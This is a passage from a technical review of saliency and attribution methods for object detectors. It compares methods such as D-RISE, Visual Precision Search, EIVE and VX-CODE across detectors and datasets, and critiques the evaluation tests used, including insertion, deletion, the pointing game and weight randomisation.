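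The 2026 paper by Gu and colleagues replaces the 63% theorem with new guarantees. These assume that the photo divides into a few meaningful blocks, and that most of the gain comes from the first segment revealed in each block. They also assume that $F$ and $G$ rise and fall together closely enough, which a user cannot easily check for a particular detector and photo.

### Results on correct and mistaken detections

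The table shows results for Grounding DINO on COCO objects that it detected correctly. D-HSIC is a detector version of the method from *Making Sense of Dependence*. It measures how strongly the output statistically depends on whether each region is visible.

| Method | Detector runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | Uses gradients | 0.310 | 0.052 | 54% |
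| D-HSIC | 1,536 | 0.378 | 0.044 | 73% |
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.441 | 0.040 | 95% |
| PhaseWin, 50 segments | 537 | 0.479 | 0.042 | 99% |
| PhaseWin, 100 segments | 2,853 | 0.514 | 0.041 | 99% |
| Visual Precision Search, 50 segments | 2,549 | 0.520 | 0.038 | 98% |
| Visual Precision Search, 100 segments | 10,100 | 0.546 | 0.038 | 99% |

The search methods score clearly higher than the others on insertion. On deletion, D-RISE is close behind Visual Precision Search and slightly ahead of PhaseWin. Chen and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' weak results to Grounding DINO, which mixes text and image features so that the gradient reflects both. The choice of layer could also be responsible, and they acknowledge that ODAM depends on it.

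The pointing scores don't hold for the detectors in the EIVE comparison, where Visual Precision Search (VPS) pointed to the object only about a third of the time. Colouring segments by rank emphasises only the first one, and segmenting or masking the photo differently could easily change which segment comes first.

To explain a detector's mistake, the search uses the true box and class as its target. Chen and colleagues count a success if, at some point as the segments are revealed in order, the detector finds the object with the right class, an IoU above 0.5 and enough confidence. They used COCO and the rare classes of LVIS, which has 1,203 classes in total. The PhaseWin figures come from the 2025 paper by Gu and colleagues.

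| Objects | D-RISE | PhaseWin, 50 segments | PhaseWin, 100 segments | Visual Precision Search, 100 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, wrong class | 50% | 51% | 64% | 70% |
| COCO, missed | 27% | 34% | 44% | 41% |
| LVIS rare, wrong class | 29% | 37% | 39% | 53% |
| LVIS rare, missed | 19% | 17% | 25% | 30% |

The 2025 PhaseWin paper lists 43% instead of 53% for Visual Precision Search on misclassified LVIS objects. The 53% figure is probably right, because it matches the gain over D-RISE that Chen and colleagues report in their text.

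A success helps an engineer because it shows that the photo contains enough evidence for the correct detection and that something in the hidden part interfered. In one photo, the suspected cause was a corkboard near the missed object. But the search tried thousands of combinations and kept those that came closest to the right answer, so some successes may be chance effects of an unnatural image. The search also hid much more than the corkboard, so covering only the corkboard and running the detector again would better test whether it caused the miss.

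### Starting from a good set

A greedy search cannot undo a poor first choice. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu et al., July 2026) proposes two ways to find a better starting point.

CoPAIR merges neighbouring segments into larger groups, scores each group and then scores pairs of the best ones. The highest-scoring candidate goes to the front of the ranking, usually after some trimming, and the ordinary search continues from there. TRACE searches for a set of exactly $k$ segments. It draws random sets of that size, keeps those with the highest scores and makes their segments more likely to be drawn in the next round. After several rounds, the best set found can start a full ranking or serve as the explanation itself.

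The experiments cover image classifiers and multimodal language models but no detectors. The mechanism would transfer easily, since a user could replace the class probability with $G(S)$. The results suggest some caution, though, because starting the greedy search with TRACE on a ResNet-101 version of the image-text model CLIP improved the insertion score from 0.668 to 0.685 but worsened the deletion score from 0.046 to 0.072. In these experiments, TRACE rewards only sets that restore the prediction, which is what insertion measures.

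Another test used wrong answers that two multimodal language models had given about whether an object was in a photo. A single TRACE mask corrected 94% of one model's wrong answers and 96% of the other's. This shows that a small part of the photo can be enough for the right answer. But the search used the right answer as its target, so someone who doesn't already know the answer can't correct the model this way.

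### The search and the test use nearly the same score

Visual Precision Search picks image segments that raise the product of IoU and class confidence. The insertion test reveals the segments in the order they were picked and measures almost the same product, so a high score on it is close to guaranteed, whether or not the map reflects what the detector depends on in the complete photo.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how direct the connection is. They ran the search with each half of the objective separately.

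| Part of the objective | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the detection: $G(S)$ | 0.537 | 0.080 |
| Destroy the detection: $1 - G(V\setminus S)$ | 0.363 | 0.038 |
| Both | 0.546 | 0.038 |

Each half does well on the test it resembles and poorly on the other. In the 2026 experiments by Gu and colleagues, the insertion test even uses the same segments as the search. If the test also fills hidden areas the same way, the search has already scored every image in it. Gradient and random-mask methods don't score the test images beforehand, and the team converts their maps from pixels to segments before testing them.

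The same objection applies to D-RISE, but less strongly, because D-RISE uses the similarity score to weight random masks and never picks a region for its effect on the curve.

Gu and colleagues see the overlap as a reason for the method's success and describe region ordering as "highly aligned with the insertion/deletion protocol". Their 2025 paper goes further and defines the aim of attribution as maximizing the area under the insertion curve. This reasoning is fair if the user wants to know which few regions are enough to produce the detection, because those are the regions the search is designed to find. It gives much weaker support to the claim that search methods are more faithful in general, because a detector may rely on different evidence when most of the photo is blank.

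Search methods compare less favourably on scores they do not optimise. The 2026 paper also ran the μFidelity correlation test on correctly classified ImageNet photos. For the CLIP model ViT-L/14, plain gradients scored 0.188, the greedy search 0.174 and PhaseWin 0.172, although the greedy search had almost twice the gradient's insertion score. This may be partly because μFidelity uses the saliency values, while a search mainly produces an order.

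A fairer comparison would test the maps with a different fill and different segments from those used in the search. Planted dots, like those in the D-RISE experiment, would be an even better test.

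## Which methods cover which task, output and type of detector?

Every family of classifier methods now has at least one version for detectors, but most versions cover only part of what a detector does. The 2025 review by Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describes 22 methods. Nine alter the image, nine use gradients, one uses relevance propagation, two build a graph of an object's parts, and one compares regions with typical examples from the training data. The last three change the detector itself, so only the other 19 can explain an already trained detector.

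The review also reports about 9,860 Google Scholar results for "Explainable AI" together with "Object Detection". These are raw search hits, so an article on self-driving cars that mentions both phrases once counts as much as one that introduces a new method for explaining detectors. A second search, with "Explainable Artificial Intelligence" spelled out, gave about 6,810 results, but the two totals can't be added because many articles appeared in both searches. Monthly hits for the first search rose from about 89 in 2022 to 376 in early 2025. Interest is clearly growing, but the hits don't show how much of that growth comes from work on explaining detectors.

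In their review, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad group methods by mechanism, but methods in the same group can differ in ways that matter to users. They place E2X, an early method for the detector SSD, with the masking methods, although it uses a form of Integrated Gradients. They also place FSOD there, although it needs the detector's internal features. The review has no group for attention or search methods, and the 22 methods it covers don't include DExT, ODSmoothGrad or Visual Precision Search (VPS).

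### The coverage table

The table divides the methods into nine narrower families. "Whole detection" means one number for the whole detection, without separate maps for the class and box edges. The text-prompted detectors are Grounding DINO and Florence-2. Published uses may exist for entries marked "No published use found", and a method may work on more detectors than the table lists. The rows for relevance propagation, LIME and Shapley values mostly follow Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad. CRP is the contrastive form of relevance propagation, and L-CRP also identifies which internal features mattered, such as those for a dog beside a frisbee.

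| Family | Classifier form | Detector form | Output explained | Detectors tested | Missed objects | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation | DExT, ODSmoothGrad | Class, each box edge | One-stage, two-stage | Yes, if a related candidate exists (DExT) | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients | DExT, Cui and Fan's method | Class, each box edge | One-stage, two-stage, transformer | Yes, if a related candidate exists (DExT) | Gradients |
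| Relevance propagation | LRP | CRP, L-CRP | Class; accounts differ on the box | One-stage | No published use found | Every layer |
| Activation maps | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM | ODAM, Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM, G-CAME | Class; each box edge with ODAM | One-stage, two-stage, transformer, text-prompted | Yes, on Grounding DINO | Activations and gradients |
| LIME | LIME | SODEx | Whole detection | One-stage | No published use found | Output only |
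| Random masks | RISE | D-RISE, D-CLOSE, D-MFPP, BODEM | Whole detection; box only with BODEM | One-stage, two-stage, transformer, text-prompted | Yes (D-RISE) | Output only |
| Shapley values | KernelSHAP | E2X, BSED, FSOD | Whole detection | One-stage | Yes (E2X) | Output only for BSED; internal signals for E2X and FSOD |
| Attention | Rollout, GAE | GAE, EIVE | Whole detection with EIVE; class or box edge with GAE | Transformer | No published use found | Attention weights; also gradients for GAE |
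| Search | Greedy search, TRACE | VPS, PhaseWin | Whole detection | Transformer, text-prompted | Yes | Output only |

### Few methods explain box edges separately

Almost all methods that produce separate maps for the box edges use gradients. Relevance propagation may be an exception, although Padmanabhan and colleagues disagree with Gwon and Howell about whether the SSD version explains the box. The review describes special rules for the layers that position the box, which suggests that the SSD version does explain it.

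Masking methods are hard to apply to box coordinates because some masks make the detection disappear, and a missing box has no coordinates. If a mask only moves the left edge of a box from 300 to 305, the method could record a shift of 5 pixels and average such shifts over many masks. Padmanabhan and colleagues entered a large number for missing boxes in their tests, but in a saliency map that number would outweigh the real shifts. For example, if 90 masks each move the edge by 5 pixels and 10 make the box disappear, entering 1,000 for each missing box makes those 10 masks account for 96% of the total.

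A user could leave out the masks that make the box disappear, or hide less of the photo each time so that this happens less often. Edge maps from masks therefore look feasible, but no published use turned up.

EIVE has a more basic limit, because the same attention weights serve both the class and the box.

Other methods could explain the positions of the box edges but are applied only to scores. Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM explains the class score, although its formula would also accept the position of an edge. *SAM-Sode* (2026), a study of detectors for tiny bacteria, applies Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM only to the confidence score of a detected box. It also limits the explanation to pixels inside the box, so its maps cannot show whether the detector relied on the surroundings.

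Few methods explain all the detections in a photo together. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried four ways of merging the saliency maps for individual detections into one picture. One of them, drawing a coloured polygon around the most important pixels for each object, received 57% of the votes in their user study. Participants could also answer that none of the four pictures was understandable. They mostly did so for photos with more than nine detections or more than three overlapping ones, although a summary would save the most time in such crowded scenes.

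### Older convolutional detectors dominate the tests

Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad divide detectors into one-stage and two-stage models and describe only convolutional examples. ODExAI, the 2025 evaluation framework by Nguyen and colleagues, mentions DETR in its background section but tests its three methods on YOLOX and Faster R-CNN. Gwon and Howell acknowledge that RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN no longer lead the benchmarks, but chose them because people can still train them with modest datasets and hardware. The older studies are still the most relevant for an engineer with a detector of that kind.

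In 2026, Xiang and colleagues narrowed the gap for transformer detectors by testing EIVE and competing methods on five DETR-type detectors. For DETR and Deformable DETR, they used low-light photos and city street scenes as well as COCO. However, the newest of the five, DINO, dates from 2022, and neither this comparison nor ODExAI includes YOLO26.

*Explaining YOLO* argued in 2022 that the special architectures of detectors hinder explanation methods. This is a problem for relevance propagation, which needs a suitable rule for each type of layer. It is also a problem for G-CAME because the method locates an object from the single grid cell behind a YOLOX score, while a DETR query can draw on every position in the image.

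The detector's architecture matters much less for methods that need only its output. SODEx was built for YOLOv4 but could run just as easily on a transformer detector, so this gap probably exists because nobody has tried it.

Text-prompted detectors fall between these two cases. The 2025 PhaseWin paper by Gu and colleagues compares activation, masking and search methods on Grounding DINO, but only masking and search methods on Florence-2. Florence-2 writes box coordinates as text, which makes gradients harder to use. Suppose it chooses the left edge from three possible positions:

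| Possible left edge | 290 | 300 | 310 | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the original photo | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 301 |
| Probability after a small change to the photo | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 303 |

The model outputs 300 both times, with the same probability, so a gradient map of that probability would miss that the change pushed the edge to the right. A gradient map of the average position would show this shift. Because the average is differentiable, gradient methods could in principle explain box edges in such models too.

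### Researchers explain correct detections more often than errors

According to *xAI-CV*, most studies in computer vision explain only correct predictions and neglect the causes of failure. The detector studies often test their maps only on correct or confident detections. Xiang and colleagues included an object only if the detector gave it the right class, with both a confidence and an IoU above 0.5. Gwon and Howell used only detections with a class score above 0.9. These filters make the results easier to compare, but they exclude the detections an engineer most needs to understand.

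The studies that cover errors mostly deal with wrong labels, badly placed boxes and missed objects, as Petsiuk and colleagues did. Gu and colleagues also study cases where Grounding DINO picks the wrong object for a phrase that describes one particular object.

Gradient methods are hard to apply to a missed object because the user has to find an output to differentiate. Gwon and Howell built two versions of their tool. The first used RetinaNet's anchor boxes directly and could also explain classes that the detector had not chosen, but it worked only on RetinaNet. The second starts from the detector's final output, which makes it easier to transfer to other detectors, but it cannot explain an object that never reaches that output.

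Activation methods can be applied to objects that a detector has missed. Gu and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ and ODAM on objects missed by Grounding DINO, though the resulting maps led to a successful detection far less often than those from search.

Nobody seems to have tried EIVE on missed objects, but it could probably explain them. The method picks the query that best fits a given class and box, and Xiang and colleagues took both from the dataset's labels in their experiments. A user could do the same for a missed bicycle, but would first have to check the chosen query's score. If every query fits badly, the map will show the attention of a query unrelated to the bicycle.

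Non-maximum suppression can delete an object that the network found. If this happens to the right-hand person in the street photo, a gradient map of their score would show why the network recognised a person, but not why the detection was deleted. It was deleted because its box overlapped the left-hand person's, so a better target is how the two boxes came to overlap. Masking can reveal this if the user tracks the final detections, since hiding the left-hand person may bring the right-hand one back.

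Some of the imbalance arises because researchers can get correct-looking detections from any photo, but need labelled photos that suit the detector's classes to find missed objects and wrong labels. Padmanabhan and colleagues used PASCAL VOC photos with detectors trained on COCO, so they had to match "sofa" to "couch" and leave out photos whose labels had no equivalent.

### Some classifier tests are hard to transfer

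Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad list 19 ways to evaluate explanations of detectors. Most measure the effect of hiding pixels, agreement with labelled boxes or agreement with human attention. None involves retraining the detector, randomising its weights or using images for which the correct explanation is known. But the list is incomplete, since Petsiuk and colleagues ran a weight randomisation test and an experiment with planted dots.

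The retraining test ROAR is the hardest to adapt to detectors. A detector can have a separate map for each object in a photo, so the tester must choose which map's pixels to remove before training the new detector. If two people overlap in the photo, removing the important pixels for one would also damage the other where they overlap. Using all the maps together would avoid this choice, but the tester could then no longer tell whether each map belongs to the right object.

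Removing pixels can also reveal where an object is. If a map correctly marks a person and the tester paints those pixels grey, the new detector can use the grey patch to place its box. Box accuracy might then stay high because the map was good, and the method would get a worse ROAR score. Filling the gaps with natural-looking content would make the patch harder to find. The compute needed to train so many detectors is another obstacle.

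Tests with known answers transfer more easily to detectors. Planting a marker, as Petsiuk and colleagues did, works with any detector the tester can retrain. A grid test needs no retraining and works on the map for a single box. As with classifiers, the other photos in the grid might affect the score, so the tester should replace them one at a time and check whether the detection changes.

Adapting FunnyBirds' artificial images for detectors would take more work, because each scene would need several objects, with parts that the tester can remove separately and surroundings that can change independently. The tester could then remove a bicycle from a street scene, leave the two people in it untouched, and measure exactly how much each person's score and box edges change.

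## How reliable are saliency maps for detectors?

Most scores for detector maps come from papers that propose a method and test it against others. A few studies compare several methods or detectors without proposing a new method. Their findings conflict on whether reliability depends mainly on the method or on the detector.

### Randomising a detector's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the two randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues to the three detectors from the DExT experiments: EfficientDet-D0, SSD and Faster R-CNN. They tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. For the weight test, they randomised 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the weight variables, starting with the last layers, and made maps for 15 detections in COCO photos.

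They judged the results by eye, comparing the map from the fully randomised detector with the original. Each combination of detector and method got a point for a good sign and lost one for a bad sign:

| The randomised detector's map... | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| traces edges | −1 | +1 |
| highlights only the explained object | −1 | +1 |
| highlights more than one object | +1 | −1 |
| has a different texture from the original | +1 | −1 |
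| shows artefacts, such as a checkerboard | −1 | +1 |
| has a different range of values from the original | +1 | −1 |

A combination with at least one good sign gets a bonus point, which the team treats as a pass. With $k$ good signs out of six, the total is therefore

$$k - (6-k) + 1 = 2k - 5 \qquad (k \geq 1)$$

EfficientDet-D0 had all six good signs, so it scored 7. Faster R-CNN with Guided Backpropagation had three good signs, because its randomised maps did not trace edges, did not single out the explained object and had a different range of values. It also had three bad signs, because the maps did not highlight several objects, kept the same texture and showed a checkerboard, so it scored 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The pass mark is very low, since a combination with five bad signs would still pass, with a score of −3.

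| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoothed Guided Backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector matters more than the method. Average scores range from 3 to 7 across detectors but only from 4.3 to 5.7 across methods. However, the four methods are two methods, each with and without smoothing, so their scores were likely to be similar. On Faster R-CNN, those two methods differed by four points, as much as the largest gap between detector averages.

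The team also measured the structural similarity between the class maps before and after randomisation. They conclude from this measure and the visible changes that all the methods pass, but they write in the captions of their example maps that Faster R-CNN fails.

The checkerboard explains the contradiction. Such patterns often arise when a layer moves its filter in steps that don't divide evenly into the filter's width. For example, if a filter three pixels wide, with all its weights equal to 1, moves two pixels at a time, then in the backward pass every second pixel receives a signal from two filter positions and the pixels in between from only one, so the gradient runs 2, 1, 2, 1. Randomizing the weights doesn't change the layout of the filters, so a grid can remain. Structural similarity stayed higher for Faster R-CNN with Guided Backpropagation because both maps contained the grid,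 even though the centre of the pattern had moved.

Noise has the opposite effect on this measure. Binder and colleagues showed for classifiers that noise gives a low similarity whether or not the original map explained anything. EfficientDet's maps turned into pure noise after randomisation, which may partly explain its good result.

The EfficientDet result is also weak evidence about Guided Backpropagation, which differs from a plain gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet has no ReLUs, so the team was in effect testing plain gradients, which had already passed on classifiers.

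Fifteen detections are also too few for fine distinctions. The table records what most of the maps showed, so a sign seen in 8 of 15 maps counts as much as one seen in all 15. The true frequency of a sign seen in 8 of 15 maps could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 79%. The team says the sample was small because of the computation needed to make maps for every box edge at every level of randomisation.

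### Training a detector on random labels

For the label test, the team trained two copies of the SSD detector on sonar images of underwater debris, because training on COCO would have taken too long. They trained one copy normally and the other with random class labels and noisy box coordinates, until the second reached an average precision of 80% on its own training images.

The two copies of the detector produced substantially different maps for a chain. For a drink carton, the normal detector's map was fairly sharp, while the other's was patchy. For other objects, the maps differed only in texture and in the size of their values. The team concludes that no method fails on this detector, and recommends testing each class separately.

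In the three examples for smoothed Integrated Gradients, the peaks of the two maps differ by a factor of more than ten trillion, and the smaller peak is around $10^{-17}$ to $10^{-16}$. The figures scale every map to the same colour range, which hides this difference. A map with values this small may contain little besides rounding error, in which case its texture is meaningless.

The test is also weaker for box edges than for classes. Noisy box coordinates still contain some information about where the object is, so the second detector could still learn to find objects roughly. A faithful map of a box edge might then look similar for both detectors.

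Although the paper's conclusion says that EfficientDet-D0 passes both the weight and the label tests, only SSD took the label test.

### Deletion and insertion in DExT

In their DExT experiments, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the same detectors and methods with deletion and insertion. Their rankings use only eight of the 28 scores. These eight track class probability or IoU, under deletion or insertion, with fixed-slot or matched-detection scoring. The team used IoU instead of movements in pixels because IoU runs from 0 to 1, like class probability.

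For each detector, the four methods are ranked from 1 to 4 on each score. Each total in the table is the sum of a method's eight ranks, so the best possible total is 8 and the worst is 32. One published rank is 7, evidently a misprint for 4.

| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 21 | 19 | 15 |
| Smoothed Guided Backpropagation | 16 | 12 | 13 |
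| Integrated Gradients | 29 | 32 | 31 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 14 | 17 | 21 |

Integrated Gradients came last on every detector, and smoothing helped it a lot. The published table puts plain Guided Backpropagation first for Faster R-CNN, but the smoothed version has a lower rank total, 13 against 15. Ranks also don't show how close the scores were. The team says that, overall, all the methods perform similarly.

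This team's two studies rank Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients in opposite orders on Faster R-CNN. Guided Backpropagation clearly beats Integrated Gradients on deletion and insertion, by 15 to 31, but loses the weight test by 1 to 5. Binder and colleagues found a similar reversal on classifiers, where the removal test may have favoured maps that highlight edges.

Another result raises doubts about whether the scores can distinguish one output from another. For EfficientDet with Guided Backpropagation, a merged class and box map was better at lowering the class probability than the class map alone.

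### What people preferred

The DExT user study gives some support for its overall preferences between methods, but it is too small to show which method people prefer for a single output, such as the left edge of an SSD box. Its 52 participants each compared seven pairs of maps, for a total of 364 comparisons. With three detectors and six pairs of methods, that is about 20 comparisons per combination, or about four for each of the five outputs (the class score and the four box edges).

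Participants preferred smoothed Guided Backpropagation for SSD and EfficientDet, and smoothed Integrated Gradients for Faster R-CNN. The team describes these preferences as consistent with the deletion and insertion results, but the method with the best rank total matches the participants' choice only for SSD. Smoothed Integrated Gradients has the best total for EfficientDet, and smoothed Guided Backpropagation has the best for Faster R-CNN.

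The instructions may also have influenced the answers. They noted that other objects had negligible importance in a map of a bowl, and described a map of a person with marked pixels elsewhere as "highly noisy". For box edges, they presented a map as good because it highlighted the region near the edge. Participants thus learned to favor maps that stay on the object, so a map that correctly showed a detector's use of context would have been at a disadvantage.

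### Are SSD's maps faithful if they barely respond to its weights?

DExT's abstract reports that SSD is explained more faithfully than the other detectors, whichever method is used, but the randomisation study reports that SSD's maps are insensitive to its weights. The same team made both claims about the same COCO detector.

SSD's lead in DExT is small. If we rank the three detectors on each of the eight scores and add up the ranks, a lower total is better. SSD totals 14 with Guided Backpropagation, against 15 for Faster R-CNN, and 14 with Integrated Gradients, against 15 for EfficientDet. With every method, SSD is last on two of the eight scores. DExT concludes that no detector clearly has better explanations, which is more cautious than its abstract.

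Comparing raw scores between detectors is a bigger problem, because the scores depend on how easily each detector loses an object in an edited photo. Suppose that deleting pixels in random order gives a deletion score of 0.30 for SSD and 0.50 for EfficientDet, and that deleting them in the order set by each detector's saliency map gives 0.25 and 0.35. SSD has the better (lower) score, but its map improves on random order by only 0.05, compared with 0.15 for EfficientDet's. DExT's rankings don't correct for this. DExT itself attributes the large gap between one-stage and two-stage detectors on box scores to Faster R-CNN's region proposals, which react more strongly to edits than fixed anchors do.

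The evidence that SSD's maps are insensitive is also mixed. The maps kept tracing edges after randomisation, but the other five signs were good, and the total of 5 is the same as for Faster R-CNN with Integrated Gradients. In the label test, maps for the SSD trained on sonar images changed.

Both findings can be true, since a map that traces edges can score well on deletion if the trained detector relies on edges. But the good score would then be weak evidence that the map shows what this particular detector learned. According to Sarpong and Commey, passing a randomisation test is necessary but not sufficient, and a good deletion score cannot make up for failing one.

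To help settle the matter, a tester could make maps with the randomised SSD and use them to delete pixels from photos shown to the trained SSD. If those maps scored almost as well as maps from the trained SSD, SSD's good result would come from the edges in the photos, not from anything the method found in the trained weights.

### ODExAI

Nguyen and colleagues use their evaluation framework, ODExAI, to compare two masking methods, D-CLOSE and D-RISE, with G-CAME, which fits a Gaussian around the object. They call the comparison a "toy experiment" and don't say how many images they used. They gave each masking method 2,000 masks.

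| Setting | Method | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game | Saliency inside the box | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, YOLOX | D-CLOSE | 0.881 | 87.9% | 35% | 70.12 |
| | D-RISE | 0.769 | 86.6% | 18% | 98.67 |
| | G-CAME | 0.644 | 94.3% | 67% | 0.43 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | D-CLOSE | 0.863 | 88.5% | 36% | 71.42 |
| | D-RISE | 0.715 | 84.1% | 21% | 99.11 |
| | G-CAME | 0.549 | 96.1% | 70% | 0.54 |
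| VOC, YOLOX | D-CLOSE | 0.676 | 81.5% | 29% | 70.94 |
| | D-RISE | 0.672 | 79.0% | 28% | 99.19 |
| | G-CAME | 0.329 | 94.0% | 58% | 0.48 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | D-CLOSE | 0.655 | 82.9% | 32% | 72.94 |
| | D-RISE | 0.577 | 80.1% | 30% | 99.98 |
| | G-CAME | 0.250 | 95.1% | 58% | 0.63 |

On each test, the methods rank in the same order in all four settings, but G-CAME ranks first on one test and last on another. On COCO with Faster R-CNN, it points to the object 96.13% of the time, against 88.49% for D-CLOSE, but its insertion score minus its deletion score is 0.549, against 0.863. G-CAME is also about 130 times faster than D-CLOSE.

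G-CAME's lead in the pointing game is unsurprising given its Gaussian. The masking methods have an advantage on insertion and deletion because they build their maps by editing photos, as those tests do. ODExAI therefore shows a real difference between the maps, but each kind of test favors one of the two designs. ODExAI also shares an author with D-CLOSE, so the comparison isn't fully independent of the methods' developers.

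ODExAI also reports sparsity, which is a map's highest value divided by its average value. Some of these figures are hard to believe. G-CAME's sparsity on COCO with YOLOX is 2.84, so the average pixel has about 35% of the peak value. With 67% of the saliency inside the box, the box would have to cover at least 0.67 × 0.35, or about 24%, of the photo. Most COCO objects are far smaller, though averages over many photos need not fit this calculation exactly. The two figures may come from maps scaled differently.

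The D-RISE results for Faster R-CNN need caution too. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) reports the same insertion, deletion and combined scores as ODExAI for both datasets. All six numbers match to three decimal places, although the paper used 5,000 masks and ODExAI reports using 2,000. Separate runs with random masks would almost never agree so closely, so the two sets of scores probably come from one measurement and should count only once.

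### Transformer detectors

The choice between a gradient method and a masking method can depend on the detector. Yamauchi and colleagues compared their own method, VX-CODE, with six earlier ones on DETR and Faster R-CNN, using 1,000 confident detections for each detector and dataset. On PASCAL VOC, measured by insertion score minus deletion score, the gradient method ODAM beat the masking method D-RISE on Faster R-CNN (0.705 to 0.577) but lost to it on DETR (0.383 to 0.523).

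The choice of layer may be a cause, since comparisons often run ODAM on DETR's convolutional features, a choice that Cui and Fan criticise. D-RISE doesn't require choosing a layer.

VX-CODE had the best combined score in all four settings. It searches for image patches that restore a detection when added to a blank image, or destroy it when removed from the original, and can choose up to three patches at a time. However, the comparison favours VX-CODE because it uses the patch order from its restoring search for the insertion test and the order from its removing search for the deletion test, while the other methods use a single map for both.

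The central claim behind VX-CODE is that a method should consider patches jointly. Choosing three patches at a time instead of one raised the combined score by only 0.003 to 0.027, so most of the lead comes from the search itself. But even choosing one patch at a time partly accounts for combinations, because the method scores each new patch together with those already chosen.

The team also trained a detector on photos, 70% of which had a square just outside the top right corner of an object's box. For one aeroplane, D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ highlighted only the square, Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ highlighted almost the whole box, and VX-CODE marked both the aeroplane and the square. All four maps explain the same detection, so the differences in this case must come from the methods. But this is only one photo, and we can't tell from the training how much the detector needed each cue.

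The 2026 comparison by Xiang and colleagues covers five DETR-type detectors. It shares four methods, one detector and one dataset with the study by Yamauchi and colleagues, so we can check directly how much the results depend on the test. The table shows both sets of scores for DETR on COCO.

| Method | Insertion: Yamauchi and colleagues | Insertion: Xiang and colleagues | Deletion: Yamauchi and colleagues | Deletion: Xiang and colleagues |
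|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.535 | 0.098 | 0.311 | 0.966 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.794 | 0.149 | 0.154 | 0.916 |
| ODAM | 0.659 | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.768 |
| D-RISE | 0.839 | 0.177 | 0.149 | 0.773 |

The two studies report very different scores. D-RISE's insertion score is 0.839 in one and 0.177 in the other, a far larger gap than between any two methods within either study. The rankings also differ. D-RISE clearly beats ODAM on insertion in one study and ties with it in the other, and only Grad-CAM's last place is the same in both. Yamauchi and colleagues tracked the similarity of box and class together, while Xiang and colleagues tracked class confidence. The studies also used different copies of DETR, different rules for selecting detections and different numbers of masks.

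The ranking of methods can also change with the dataset. With DETR as the detector, D-RISE beat ODAM on ExDark, a dataset of low-light photos, in both class insertion (0.367 to 0.301) and the pointing game (84% to 73%). On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, ODAM beat D-RISE in both, with 58% to 40% in the pointing game. But the insertion scores on Cityscapes, which ranged from 0.002 to 0.011 across all methods, are too low to mean much. EIVE, the team's own method, led Visual Precision Search by only 0.0109 to 0.0108, which is no evidence that its maps are better.

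Search and masking methods did better than gradient methods in the 2026 PhaseWin study by Gu and colleagues. On COCO, random masks had about twice the insertion score of the gradient-based ODAM (0.154 to 0.075), and the best search reached 0.216. The order was the same on the rare classes of LVIS. The searches optimise nearly what insertion measures, so the random masks' lead over ODAM is more informative than the searches' lead.

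There is little evidence from randomisation tests on saliency maps for transformer detectors. Xiang and colleagues did not run one on EIVE, where it would be especially useful because cross-attention could still follow the outlines of objects after the layers that turn queries into classes and boxes had been randomised. Yamauchi and colleagues report sanity checks for VX-CODE, but a method that uses only the detector's outputs is less likely to fail them, since randomising the weights changes those outputs directly.

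### Method, detector or test?

The published tables allow a rough comparison of these influences. For each study below, the gap between methods is the difference between the best and worst methods' average scores across detectors and datasets. The other gaps are calculated the same way. The figures for Yamauchi and colleagues cover the six earlier methods but not VX-CODE.

| Study | Score | Gap between methods | Gap between detectors | Gap between datasets |
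|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padmanabhan and colleagues, weight test | Visual score, up to 7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | One dataset |
| ODExAI | Insertion minus deletion | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | Insertion minus deletion | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Xiang and colleagues, COCO | Insertion minus deletion | 0.29 | 0.52 | One dataset |

Reliability depended mainly on the detector in the weight test, but the saliency method mattered more in ODExAI and in the study by Yamauchi and colleagues. Part of the reason is that Padmanabhan and colleagues compared closely related methods, while the other studies included methods as different as Grad-CAM and D-RISE.

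The large gap between detectors in the last row comes mostly from the detectors rather than the maps. Class deletion scores lie between 0.73 and 0.97 for every method on DETR and between 0.17 and 0.20 for every method on DAB-DETR. Even Grad-CAM has a much better deletion score on DAB-DETR than EIVE has on DETR. DAB-DETR also has the lowest insertion scores of the five, which suggests that it easily loses objects in any edited photo. A tester could subtract this effect by scoring a random order of pixels on each detector.

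Cui and Fan would reject all of these scores. They argue that pointing tests assume the detector is good and relies on the regions people look at, and that removal tests ignore how parts work together. In their example of a couple with a child, there would be no child without the father, so a removal test would give him full credit for the child. This objection is strong against scoring parts one at a time but weaker against deletion curves, which remove parts cumulatively and never add up separate credits. Even so, the two DETR studies disagree, which shows that a deletion or insertion score means little outside the test that produced it.

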